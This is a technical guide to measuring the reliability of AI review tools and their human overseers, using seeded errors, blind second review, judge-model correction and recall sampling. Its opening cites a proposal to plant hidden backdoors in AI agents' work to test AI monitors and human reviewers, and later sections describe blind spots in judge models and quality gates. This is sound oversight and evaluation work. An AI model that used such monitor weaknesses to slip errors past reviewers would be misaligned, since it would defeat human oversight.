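Guidance and policy proposals already include testing review with planted errors. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, suggests "mystery shopping" exercises with deliberately misleading information to check that human review is meaningful. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, in the work of AI agents at AI companies and measuring the share that gets past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers.

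Once the team knows c, it can rearrange the override formula to estimate how bad the tool is:

e = (override rate − f) / (c − f)

In the bad week, this gives (0.11 − 0.05) / (0.35 − 0.05) = 0.20, which is the true share of wrong findings. In practice the answer is less exact, because the margin of error on the catch rate is about 20 percentage points in either direction with 20 seeded errors, and about 10 points with 80, collected over four weeks. Even if the team knew f and the override rate exactly, 80 seeded errors would only narrow the share of wrong findings to between about 15% and 30%, which is enough to show that 10% is no longer plausible.

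The result depends heavily on which errors the team plants. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers six tasks each with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%), ranging from 8% for one task to 75% for another. They readily identified faulty code when the checks failed visibly. A team that plants only absurd findings will therefore overestimate its catch rate. It is better to plant real findings from earlier weeks that an expert has since confirmed as wrong. The mix of easy and hard errors should stay the same from month to month so that the results are comparable.

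Twenty seeds add only 2.5% to the 800 weekly decisions. The bigger risk is that someone acts on one, for example by asking a supplier to change a good clause, so the software has to reveal each seed as soon as the reviewer has decided and before the finding goes anywhere else. The team must also leave seeds out of the override rate. In a normal week, including them would raise the rate from 11.5% (92 of 800) to 12.9% (106 of 820) with no change in the tool. Reviewers should know that tests take place, because people who discover a secret test may well resent it, but they should not know which findings are tests.

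Revealing the seeds also gives reviewers feedback they usually lack. In the programming study, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed before they began the second round, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain some of the improvement. The effect of a warning can also wear off quickly. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, but they are a reason to spread seeds through the week. If the seeds make people more alert, the company benefits, but the measured catch rate will be higher than in a team without seeds.

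### A second opinion on the findings people accepted

In a blind second review, another expert judges a random sample of findings without knowing what the first person decided. Unlike seeding, this uses the tool's real errors. Sampling accepted findings is most efficient because that is where the undetected errors are. People accept 708 findings in a normal week, of which 24 (3.4%) are wrong, and 712 in the bad week, of which 104 (14.6%) are wrong. A sample of 100 accepted findings would turn up about 3 errors in the normal week and about 15 in the bad one, although the override rate is nearly the same in both. A smaller sample of overridden findings would show how often people reject correct ones, which gives f.

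The main drawback of having experts recheck findings is the time it takes. If a careful second look takes 15 minutes, 100 findings take 25 hours. A team could instead check 25 a week and combine four weeks of results, which takes about six hours a week but delays the answer. Experts also disagree, so some apparent errors will be matters of opinion, and someone has to settle them.

The second reviewer can also suffer from automation bias, so it is safer to hide the assistant's conclusion as well as the first reviewer's decision. For example, the team can ask what a clause says about late payment before showing the finding that calls it unfair. In the heart-sound study, people's judgments stayed steady until they saw the AI's recommendation, and cognitive forcing did not stop them from changing their minds afterwards. The team should therefore count the second reviewer's first answer.

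Asking the original reviewer to check again is a weaker substitute. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) found that people who researched an AI's answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong. In another experiment in the paper, reading arguments for both possible answers made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

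If the team uses a panel instead of one expert, the panel should stay the same size. Shi and colleagues found that older data had given one of their unassisted panels about seven answers per question, compared with about three for the assisted panels. The unassisted panel seemed better only because more people had voted, so they removed the older data before comparing the conditions.

### Time spent on each decision

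The software can easily measure how long people take over each decision. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Their confidence was much less informative, since they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect. Counting clicks would not have helped much either, because people who caught the defect spent a larger share of their time not typing, possibly because they were reading.

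A fall in decision time can have harmless causes, though. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) shows that reading times fell during the mammography experiment, which could mean that readers grew careless or that they became familiar with the software. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested a new interface for checking the work of AI agents. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. Shi and colleagues found that much longer completion times did not consistently make people more accurate.

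Time per decision is best used to choose which findings to check more closely. If the median time for interpretations of clauses drops from three minutes to 40 seconds, the team can plant more seeds among those findings or send more of them for second review. Time per decision shouldn't be a target for individuals, because people can easily leave a finding open while they do something else. If a whole team has sped up, the cause may be too much work, and the ICO tells organizations in its guidance to give reviewers a manageable caseload.

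### Why the override rate is still worth keeping

None of these measures replaces the override rate. Collecting it takes almost no extra work, because people are making the decisions anyway, and it covers every kind of finding every day. A second review of 25 findings a week could take a month to reveal a problem that shows up in the override rate within hours.

The override rate is best at detecting sudden, obvious failures. Suppose a software update makes the hypothetical tool cite clauses from the wrong contract, so that 40% of its findings are wrong. Reviewers catch 90% of these because the mistake is obvious, and they still override 5% of the correct findings. The override rate jumps from 11.5% to 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 39%. Even if reviewers caught only 35% of the wrong findings, the rate would still rise to 17%.

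The heart-sound experiment also supports this. Its accuracy figures imply that the physicians overrode between 9% and 29% of the AI's recommendations in the first block, depending on how many of its few errors they caught. In the last block they overrode 58%. The rate at least doubled, so someone watching the combined figures could have spotted that the AI had become less reliable, even though most of the physicians did not notice.

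A fall in the override rate can also indicate a problem. If the tool stays the same but the catch rate halves, the override rate drops from 11.5% to 8%. This could look like good news on a dashboard, but people now accept 52 wrong findings a week instead of 24. The chart therefore needs a lower control limit as well as an upper one, and a team that sees the rate drop should check the latest seeded errors before treating the drop as an improvement.

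## Measuring findings the evidence does not support

The override rate depends on whether people notice mistakes. The unsupported-finding rate does not, because someone compares findings with their evidence whether or not a reviewer objected to them:

unsupported-finding rate = unsupported findings / all findings checked against their evidence

Signals from live use cannot replace this comparison. For example, Atlassian's code resolution rate measures how often code changed after a comment, not how often the evidence supported the comment.

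A finding is unsupported if the cited passage does not exist, if the passage does not say what the finding claims, or if the finding relies on material that was not in the tool's input. The table shows how a checker would label five findings from the invented tool.

| Finding | What the checker sees | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 19 gives up the right to audit the supplier | The contract ends at clause 17 | Unsupported: no such passage |
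| Clause 8 lets the supplier leave without notice | Clause 8 requires 30 days' notice | Unsupported: the passage says something else |
| This supplier often delivers late | The software gave the model no delivery records | Unsupported: the tool never saw the material |
| Clause 3 misspells "liability" | It does | Supported but trivial |
| Clause 11 caps liability at $50,000, which is too low | The cap is there, but the contract is worth only $10,000 | Supported but wrong |

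The same failures occur in code review. *HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for checking comments by Atlassian's review tool. In one example, a developer had changed how a program fetches a user's details, and the tool warned of SQL injection, an attack that slips commands into a database query. The change contained no query, so the warning depended on code the tool had not seen. In another, the tool recommended a function for values that may be missing, although the line it criticized showed that the value was ordinary text.

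Small distortions may be more common than invented citations. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions from memory and compared its claims with four European heart guidelines. Of the 59 distinct errors that an expert confirmed, 25 were wrong numbers and 14 changed the strength or logic of a recommendation. Only six cited a place in a guideline for something it did not contain. A review tool is given the document, so its mix of errors may differ. But a program that only checks whether clause 8 exists would still miss a finding that the clause requires no notice when it actually requires 30 days.

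Trivial findings need their own label. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers. They judged whether each criticism was correct, then whether the correct ones were significant, then whether those with at least some significance had enough evidence. GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct less often than those of the best human reviewer of each paper (86.2% against 92.3%), but its correct criticisms were more significant, a difference that a single quality score would have hidden.

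GPT-5.2 also gave enough evidence for 97.1% of the criticisms that reached the last question. The scientists never rated the evidence for criticisms they had already judged incorrect, which probably included most of the invented problems, so the unsupported rate across all its criticisms could be higher than 2.9%. A team that wants to measure the unsupported-finding rate should therefore check the evidence for every sampled finding before asking whether it matters.

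### Checking a sample by hand

The team starts with a random sample of all the tool's findings, including those that nobody answered. A sample of complaints or overridden findings would contain far more errors than a random one. Suppose the team draws 200 of the invented tool's findings.

The checker splits each finding into claims that could be true or false separately. "Clause 14 lets the supplier raise prices by 8% a year, but company policy allows only 3%" contains one claim about the contract and one about the policy. If the policy actually allows 5%, the second claim is false even though the contract does break the policy. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues apply a strict rule that counts a whole comment as unsupported if any claim in it is unsupported, so findings with more claims fail more often. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being unsupported, a finding with one claim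 fails 2% of the time and one with four claims fails about 8% of the time. The team should record the number of claims per finding, because a new prompt that produces longer findings could raise the unsupported-finding rate without making individual claims less reliable.

Next, the checker compares each claim with the original document and with the text the model read. If a conversion error turned 80 days into 8, the finding matches the model's input but not the contract. It should still count as unsupported because the user will look at the contract. The label should show that the conversion caused the error.

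A written rule keeps such decisions consistent from month to month. It has to cover claims that are true but that the cited evidence does not show, and claims based on an old version of a policy. Masimov and colleagues reviewed 606 flags from an automatic checker and found that 50 concerned claims that were correct according to another source, and 37 concerned claims that followed a different version of the guideline. For a review tool, it makes sense to count both kinds as unsupported, since a reader who follows the citation will not find the claim there.

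Two people should label some of the findings independently. The share of labels on which they agree can be misleading when unsupported findings are rare. Suppose two people label the same 100 findings and each marks five as unsupported, but only three of these are the same. They agree on 96 of the 100 findings but on only three of the seven that either of them marked. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

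kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.58.

For 88.0% of criticisms in the study by Kim and colleagues, pairs of scientists agreed on whether the evidence was sufficient, but kappa was only 0.12. Kim and colleagues attribute this gap to the uneven split between the labels and prefer another statistic, Gwet's AC1, which gives 0.86. But an audit of unsupported findings depends on the rare label, "poorly supported". If both scientists in each pair used that label about equally often, the figures imply that both applied it to only about one in ten of the criticisms that either of them marked. Practice and discussion seem to help. The two researchers who labeled comments for *HalluJudge* worked in three batches and settled their disagreements after each one, and their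 kappa rose from 0.78 to 0.84.

The last step is to report the rate with an interval. If 10 of the 200 findings are unsupported, the rate is 5%. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small percentages:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.05, n = 200 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the Wilson interval runs from about 2.7% to 9.0%. The more familiar formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 2.0% to 8.0%. That formula is unreliable when the sample contains no unsupported findings, because it gives an interval from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval for 0 out of 200 runs from 0% to 1.9%. Neither interval accounts for labelers' mistakes. The sample size the team needs depends on how quickly it wants to detect a change.

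### Letting a model do the checking

If each check takes six minutes, 200 findings take 20 hours. A second AI model, called a judge model, can check all 1,000 of the assistant's findings every week. *HalluJudge* prompts a language model with the code change and the comment to produce a score from 0 (the change supports every claim) to 4 (the change supports none), with a short explanation. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues tried four strategies with two models.

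| Strategy | What the prompt contains | F1 with Gemini 3 | F1 with GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | A definition and the scoring scale | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Few-shot | The same, plus five scored examples | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Multi-step | The same, plus a fixed series of checks | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Tree of thoughts | Instructions to look for evidence both for and against the comment, match each claim to the code, then decide | 0.85 | 0.76 |

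F1 combines the judge's precision (the share of its flags that are right) with its recall (the share of unsupported comments that it flags), as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The best F1, 0.85, came from tree of thoughts with Gemini 3. The advertised average cost of $0.009 per check is for the direct strategy, which had an F1 of 0.82. Tree of thoughts cost about half a cent more per check. Either would be cheap for the invented tool, at roughly $9 a week for the direct strategy or $14 for tree of thoughts. Averaging the scores from all four strategies with Gemini 3 gave an F1 of 0.81, lower than tree of thoughts alone.

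These scores come from 143 comments, of which people had labeled 32, or 22%, as unsupported. Precision would be lower when checking a tool that makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a judge catches 85% of unsupported findings and wrongly flags 5% of supported ones. Among the invented tool's 1,000 findings, the judge would flag about 42 of the 50 unsupported ones and about 48 of the 950 supported ones. More than half of its flags would be false, so the team shouldn't let the judge delete findings automatically.

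*HalluJudge* also reports an average of 67% agreement with developers' preferences, which is weaker evidence than it sounds. Developers had rated 557 comments, giving 370 of them (66%) a thumbs-up and the rest a thumbs-down. With the direct strategy and Gemini 3, 69% of the comments that the judge passed had a thumbs-up, and the judge passed 65% of the comments with a thumbs-up. The 67% is the average of these two figures. They imply that developers also liked a little over 60% of the comments that the judge flagged, so a flag was a poor predictor of whether developers would like a comment. This doesn't show that the judge was wrong about the evidence, because people can like a comment without checking its support. The judge was also given only the code change, so it could have flagged comments that other parts of the program supported. A judge for the invented tool would need the company's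 purchasing rules as well as the contract.

### Correcting the judge's count

A judge can make many mistakes on individual findings and still help to estimate the overall rate, as long as the team knows how often it makes each kind of mistake. Sensitivity is the share of unsupported findings that the judge flags, which is the same as its recall. Specificity is the share of supported findings that it passes. The judge's observed rate follows the same formula as the override rate, with sensitivity in place of the catch rate and 1 − specificity in place of the share of correct findings that people reject:

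observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

With a true rate of 5%, sensitivity of 0.85 and specificity of 0.95, the observed rate is 0.05 × 0.85 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) rearranges this equation to find the true rate. The result is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

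For the invented tool, this gives (0.09 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.80 = 5%.

The correction matters most when what is being counted is rare. Kim and colleagues used a judge to measure how often two reviewers of the same paper made the same criticism. On 164 human-labeled pairs of criticisms, the judge had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. The corrected overlap between human reviewers was 3.4%. With those error rates, the uncorrected figure would have been about 6%, and roughly half of the matches would have been false.

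Any error in the estimates of sensitivity and specificity carries over into the corrected rate. Suppose the team tested the judge on 200 supported findings and it passed 190. Its measured specificity is 0.95, but the Wilson interval runs from 0.91 to 0.973. The corrected rate is about zero if the specificity is 0.91 and nearly 8% if it is 0.973. That range is no more precise than the original audit of 200 findings. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty and a way to divide the labeling effort that shortens the interval.

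The judge is more useful for detecting changes, because a fixed error in its specificity largely cancels out when the team compares two weeks. If the observed rate rises from 9% to 13% and the judge has not changed, the true rate has risen by about 0.04 / 0.80, or five percentage points. A small manual sample could easily miss a change this large.

The number at the bottom of the correction, sensitivity + specificity − 1, shows how well the judge separates unsupported findings from supported ones. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, explains that the estimate becomes unstable as this number approaches zero. In simulations, a method called PPI++ held up better with weak judges. It starts from the rate that people found in a labeled sample and adjusts it:

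estimated rate = rate found by people + λ × (judge's rate on all findings − judge's rate on the labeled sample)

The weight λ is chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. Suppose people found 5% of the sampled findings unsupported, while the judge flagged 8% of the sample and 9% of all findings. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 5.5%.

Very small test sets can produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether the items that models recommended existed in a catalog. For one catalog, the estimate of the judge's specificity rested on three labeled items, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The labeling form also showed people the judge's verdict, which pulls their labels toward it. People should label without seeing the verdict, as in a second review.

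No formula can correct a count of zero. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent's automatic quality gate failed none of 100 conversations, although people confirmed 23 defects in them. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge behind the gate wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, and 114 of these concerned order confirmations or the cart. However, the judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalization, so it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The gate did not use these scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not respond or broke a fixed rule. Seeding a few errors, such as findings that cite missing clauses, would show whether a judge's flags reach the weekly count.

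### When the judge changes

A judge can drift too, since it is also a model and its provider may update it. If an update raises the judge's specificity from 0.95 to 0.97 while the review tool stays the same, the observed rate falls from 9% to 7.1%. If the team still uses the old specificity, the corrected rate falls from 5% to 2.6%, and the tool's rate of unsupported findings appears to have nearly halved.

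Fiedler cites existing guidance to rerun a judge on the same human-labeled set whenever the judge changes. A frozen test set of findings works for this. If the provider allows it, the team should also run the old and new judges side by side on a week of live findings to tell how much of any jump comes from the judge. The number of checks per finding must also stay fixed, because flagging a finding if any of three checks marks it unsupported will produce more flags than using a single check.

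Changing the review tool can also make the old error rates invalid, even if the judge stays the same. Fiedler used Mistral Large to judge answers to biology exam questions. The judge's sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. Correcting one model's score with error rates measured on the other model's answers can even make the worse model appear better. The study did not use review findings, but a team that replaces the model behind its review tool should still label some of the new model's findings before trusting the corrected rate.

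### Repeated checks and extra judges

Running the same check again can find many more errors. Masimov and colleagues had a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, compare each claim in GPT-5.4's answers with passages retrieved from the guidelines. They ran the check three times with each of four retrieval methods. A single run found 35.6% to 41.2% of the 59 confirmed errors, depending on the retrieval method, while three runs together found 71% to 80%. The true shares are probably lower, because the 59 include only errors that at least one of the runs had flagged.

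More runs also produce more false flags. Only 44.7% to 50.6% of flags marked real errors. Claims flagged under all four retrieval methods were real errors 56.4% of the time, compared with 26% for claims flagged under only one. Acting on flags automatically is therefore risky. When the system rewrote the claims it had flagged, it introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors left in the final answers.

When two judge models disagree about a claim, it is worth asking a person to check it. Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 recheck 300 claims that the smaller model had accepted, and it disputed 11. An expert who saw neither verdict found that three of the 11 (27.3%) were wrong, compared with two of 89 (2.2%) sampled from the rest. The difference is large, but it is based on only five wrong claims.

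The disputed claims still contained only a minority of the errors. If 2.2% of the 289 undisputed claims were wrong, both judges had accepted six or seven errors, compared with three among the disputed claims. A team that checks only disputes would miss most of the errors, so it also needs to check a random sample of the undisputed claims. To calculate the overall rate, it has to weight the two groups by size. Combining the checked claims without weighting gives 5 errors in 100, or 5%, whereas weighting gives (289/300) × 2.2% + (11/300) × 27.3%, or about 3.2%.

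Adding judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. For *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) took correct records of AI agents working in a simulated hospital system and made 416 faulty copies, each with one seeded error, such as a tenfold dose or a skipped blood test. Six judge models assessed both versions, and Ghafouri scored each judge by the share of faulty versions it flagged minus the share of correct ones it flagged. The best judge scored 0.81. Combining all six raised this only to about 0.85, because their errors largely overlapped.

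The hardest errors were values the agent had misreported from the patient's record, which closely resemble findings that misstate a clause. The average score for these errors was only 0.45. In nine of 40 reviewed "safe" verdicts, the explanation acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record. For errors like these, the judge might need a clearer rule about what to flag.

The information the judges saw mattered far more than the number of judges. When they saw only the final answer, they could not tell faulty versions from correct ones and flagged more than half of the correct ones. Adding the hospital system's responses to a list of the agent's actions raised the average score by 0.39. Adding the agent's reasoning made the judges worse at catching misreported values. A judge of contract findings should therefore see the full text of the cited clause, but probably not the assistant's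 reasoning.

Adding a different kind of check can catch more errors than adding another model. In Ghafouri's experiment, a majority vote of the judges caught 87% of the seeded errors and a program with fixed rules caught 71%, but together they caught 97%. For the invented tool, a simple program could check that each cited clause exists, that quotations match the contract word for word and that the numbers agree. The judge could then mainly check meaning. Both should use the original contract, because a judge that reads the same faulty conversion as the assistant may accept a finding based on a conversion error.

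### Why a few false findings matter so much

If 5% of findings are unsupported, someone who reads 20 contracts a week has an 87% chance of seeing at least one unsupported finding that week. The invented tool reports an average of two findings per contract, so that person sees about 40 findings, and the chance that at least one is unsupported is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰. After seeing one, the person may feel the need to check every citation, which removes much of the tool's benefit.

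For *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) surveyed and interviewed 50 experienced code reviewers at a large technology company. The reviewers' top priority was catching critical bugs, but they also stressed that irrelevant comments undermine trust, and one view was that "even one false positive can erode trust." Early feedback from a team using the company's tool also suggested that developers were especially sensitive to false alarms. These reactions are self-reported, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet run a formal user study. The reactions are understandable, though, because five experienced developers took about six minutes to verify the comments on each unfamiliar case.

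Lu and colleagues calculate a false alarm rate by dividing the number of false alarms by the number of comments for each merge request (another name for a pull request), then averaging over all merge requests. This average can differ greatly from the share of all comments that are false. If one contract has one finding, which is false, and another has nine, all sound, the average per contract is 50%, although only one finding in ten is false. The average per contract is worth reporting next to the unsupported-finding rate because it shows how bad a typical review looks.

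The two rates are not interchangeable, because Lu and colleagues count every comment unrelated to a known serious bug as a false alarm, even if it is correct. They tested 45 merge requests that had caused real losses. In one of their better setups, adding a model that rechecked each comment lowered the false alarm rate from 87.8% to 75.4%, but it also lowered the share of serious bugs that the tool reported from 31.1% to 20.0%.

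## Measuring the problems the tool misses

The override rate and the unsupported-finding rate are both calculated from the tool's reported findings, so both can improve when the tool reports fewer findings and misses more problems. For example, the tightened filter described earlier removes 80 wrong findings and 300 correct ones a week. This example assumes that half of the wrong findings are still unsupported, that reviewers behave as in a normal week, and that the tool was missing 100 real problems a week before the change.

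| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported | 1,000 | 620 |
| Wrong findings | 100 | 20 |
| Override rate | 11.5% | 7.1% |
| Unsupported-finding rate | 5% | 1.6% |
| Real problems missed | 100 | 400 |
| Recall | 90% | 60% |

The override rate falls by more than a third and the unsupported-finding rate by two thirds, while the tool misses four times as many problems. A dashboard built from findings will not show the last two rows.

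Switching to a more cautious model can have the same effect. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) tested two of Anthropic's older models on 50 real pull requests in which people had listed 136 problems worth raising. Claude Haiku 4.5 found 56 of the problems and raised 116 false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 30 and raised 55 false alarms. A team that moved from Haiku to Sonnet would get about half as many false alarms and slightly higher precision (35% instead of 33%), but recall would drop from 41% to 22%.

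Developers notice problems the tool misses when they read the same code. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), the most frequent problem with AI review was that it missed some important issues. About 54% of respondents said this happened at least half the time.

To estimate recall, a team has to read work in which the tool found nothing, plant problems of its own, or trace later failures back to the review. Rechecking more findings does not help, because the findings look the same however many problems the tool missed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that no method that uses only the findings can rule out the worst case, in which every document without a finding contains a problem.

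### Sampling the work in which nothing was found

Lawyers who use software to pick out relevant documents for a lawsuit often check a random sample of what the software left behind. The share of that sample that turns out to be relevant is the elusion rate. Relativity's *Prompt Criteria validation statistics*, a guide to the company's AI tool for legal review, paraphrases it as "How much of what we're leaving behind is relevant?" For a review tool, the equivalent is:

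elusion rate = sampled documents with a problem / documents sampled from those without findings

Suppose the invented tool reports nothing in 300 of the week's 500 contracts. In 108 of the other 200, it correctly reports a serious problem. An expert reads 100 of the 300 unflagged contracts, chosen at random, and finds a serious problem in four. The elusion rate is 4%, which implies that the tool missed serious problems in about 12 of the 300.

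recall = found / (found + estimated missed) = 108 / (108 + 12) = 90%

This estimate rests on only four contracts. The Wilson interval for 4 out of 100 is 1.6% to 9.8%, or 4.7 to 29.5 of the 300 contracts, so recall could be from about 79% to 96%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give an exact one-sided bound that accounts for the expert having read a third of the 300 contracts. With 95% confidence, the tool missed at most 24 contracts, so recall is at least 82%. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that a common shortcut based on the normal distribution produces intervals that too often fail to contain the true recall.

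Recall can be low even when the elusion rate is low. If the tool had found only 12 problem contracts instead of 108, the same 4% elusion rate would mean a recall of 12 / 24, or 50%. The team should always report the number of problems found alongside the elusion rate.

Even a large random sample can also give an imprecise estimate of recall, because only the relevant documents in it count toward recall. Vendors often describe a random sample of 385 documents as accurate to within five percentage points, but *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) points out that the margin of error for recall is several times larger. In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalyzed a legal review in which an expert had judged a random sample of 1,000 documents. Only 73 were relevant, so the AI tool's estimated recall of 87.7% had an interval from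 77.9% to 94.2%.

Finding no problems in the sample is reassuring only if the sample is large. To be 95% confident that the tool missed problems in fewer than four of the 300 contracts, the expert would have to read about 160 of them and find nothing. At half an hour each, that is 80 hours, so most teams will have to spread the reading over several weeks, as with second reviews of findings.

The sample also covers only contracts without findings. A tool may report a spelling mistake in a contract and miss an unlimited liability clause, so the expert should read some of the flagged contracts in full too. Contracts that the tool could not read completely should be counted separately. A second AI model is not a safe substitute for the expert, because models can miss the same problems. When Kumar and colleagues ran five models on 150 code samples, none of the five found anything in 19 of them.

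Recall depends on whose judgment counts as correct. In the review that Cormack and Grossman studied, junior reviewers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those that the junior reviewers had accepted. The original comparison reported 88% recall for the AI tool and 64% for an older machine-learning method, but the older method's figure counted only documents that the junior reviewers had also accepted. When both methods' results were filtered this way, the AI tool reached 59.5% recall and the older method 64%. Without the filter, they reached 88% and 97%.

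A team should therefore say whether its recall figure describes the tool alone or the tool together with its reviewers. If the hypothetical tool has a recall of 90% and reviewers reject 5% of its correct findings, the tool finds and reviewers accept 85.5% of the real problems.

Each estimate applies to one version of the tool and one body of work. Relativity's *Prompt Criteria validation in Review Center* tells users to draw a new sample after changing the prompt or the set of documents. A team that uses the problems the tool missed to improve its prompt also needs a fresh sample to measure the improvement, because it wrote the new prompt after seeing the answers for the old sample.

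### Planting known problems

A team can test the tool without searching for rare misses by planting a known number of problems in copies of the reviewed work. With contracts, it might remove the cap on liability or cut the notice period from 30 days to three, then run the tool on the changed copies. If the tool finds 34 of 40 planted problems, its recall on them is 85%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 71% to 93%. Reviewers never need to see the copies, unlike errors seeded in the tool's output, which they have to see.

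The tool should get credit only if its finding describes the planted problem, because a tool that criticizes everything will also criticize the faulty clause. For example, *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested whether 12 models could judge if hardware design code was correct. Llama 3.3 labeled 74% of the faulty designs as faulty but identified the actual defect in only 41%.

Comparing two versions of a tool takes more than a handful of cases. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026) describes a comparison on eight cases that was too small to show a difference. For the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, at least six of the eight cases would have had to change, all in the same direction.

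*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, October 2026), a case study, tested how well planted errors predict performance on real ones. It examined a monthly AI audit that looks for outdated statements in the documentation of a private collection of files. The answer key contained 47 statements that had really gone out of date and 20 planted errors. Three of Anthropic's models each ran the audit three times.

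| Model | Mean recall, planted errors | Mean recall, real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 65% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 80% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83% | 41% |

The models found planted errors 1.6 to 2.5 times as often as real ones. A test using only planted errors would have slightly favored Opus, but Sonnet found more of the real ones. Opus had delegated file reading to Haiku, which may have held it back. At least 93% of the findings in every run were correct, so someone who read only the audit reports would have been impressed.

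The true gap may be wider, because an earlier AI audit found 22 of the 47 real errors, which biases the answer key toward errors that AI can find. All nine runs together still missed 12. But the test used one person's collection of files and only 20 planted errors, so another team should not use the ratio to correct its own results.

### Why planted problems are easier to find

Part of the gap comes from which errors are planted. In the documentation audit, the models found wrong schedules in all 27 chances, but wrong descriptions of what a program does in only 6 of 18. A schedule that contradicts a table elsewhere is easy to plant, score and find. If most planted errors are of this kind, recall will look high.

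Real problems also tend to be harder to spot than planted ones. By the time a contract reaches the tool, its drafter and perhaps a colleague have already removed the mistakes they could see, whereas planted mistakes are added after that review.

Planted problems may be easier to catch than real ones, even in otherwise identical work. Mahmud tested this with two versions of each of 42 hardware designs. One version had a real bug, made by an AI model that had tried to write the design, and the other had a bug that a program had inserted by changing a single operation. The 12 models tested missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 inserted ones (1.8%). Mahmud suggests that a single swapped symbol is easy to notice, while a bug in generated code is surrounded by lines written to look right.

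Test cases are often unusually short, too. Kumar and colleagues used planted bugs in code changes with a median length of 5 lines, and real bugs in changes with a median of 117. Haiku's F1 was 0.847 on the planted bugs and 0.066 on the real ones. These scores exaggerate the difference, because the answer key for the real bugs counted every passage changed by a later fix as a bug, and some of those passages were probably harmless. Haiku's F1 was 0.364 on the 50 pull requests where people had listed the problems.

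A team can narrow the gap by planting real problems from past contracts in new contracts of ordinary length. Even then, the test is better for tracking changes in recall than for estimating recall itself. If recall on the same planted problems falls from 85% to 60%, the tool has almost certainly got worse, but the original 85% may have been too high. The elusion sample gives a better idea of actual recall.

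### Tracing failures back to the review

The team may eventually learn of the most important problems when a supplier enforces a clause that nobody noticed, a customer complains, or an engineer has to undo a change after release. The team can then find the review in its log and check whether the tool reported the problem. Rerunning the current version on the same contract or code change shows whether the tool would still miss the problem.

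*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a collection of 1,800 review tasks that test whether AI reviewers can find known bugs. Some tasks use pull requests that introduced bugs people later fixed, and the rest use bugs that human reviewers had caught. Anthropic has also rerun its own code reviewer on a faulty change.

The software company Datadog ran OpenAI's Codex on pull requests that had contributed to past incidents, according to OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026). It then asked the engineers responsible whether the feedback would have made a difference. They said yes in more than 10 cases, about 22% of the incidents examined. This is the vendor's own account of a customer, and the engineers already knew what had gone wrong. OpenAI also does not report how many false alarms accompanied the useful comments.

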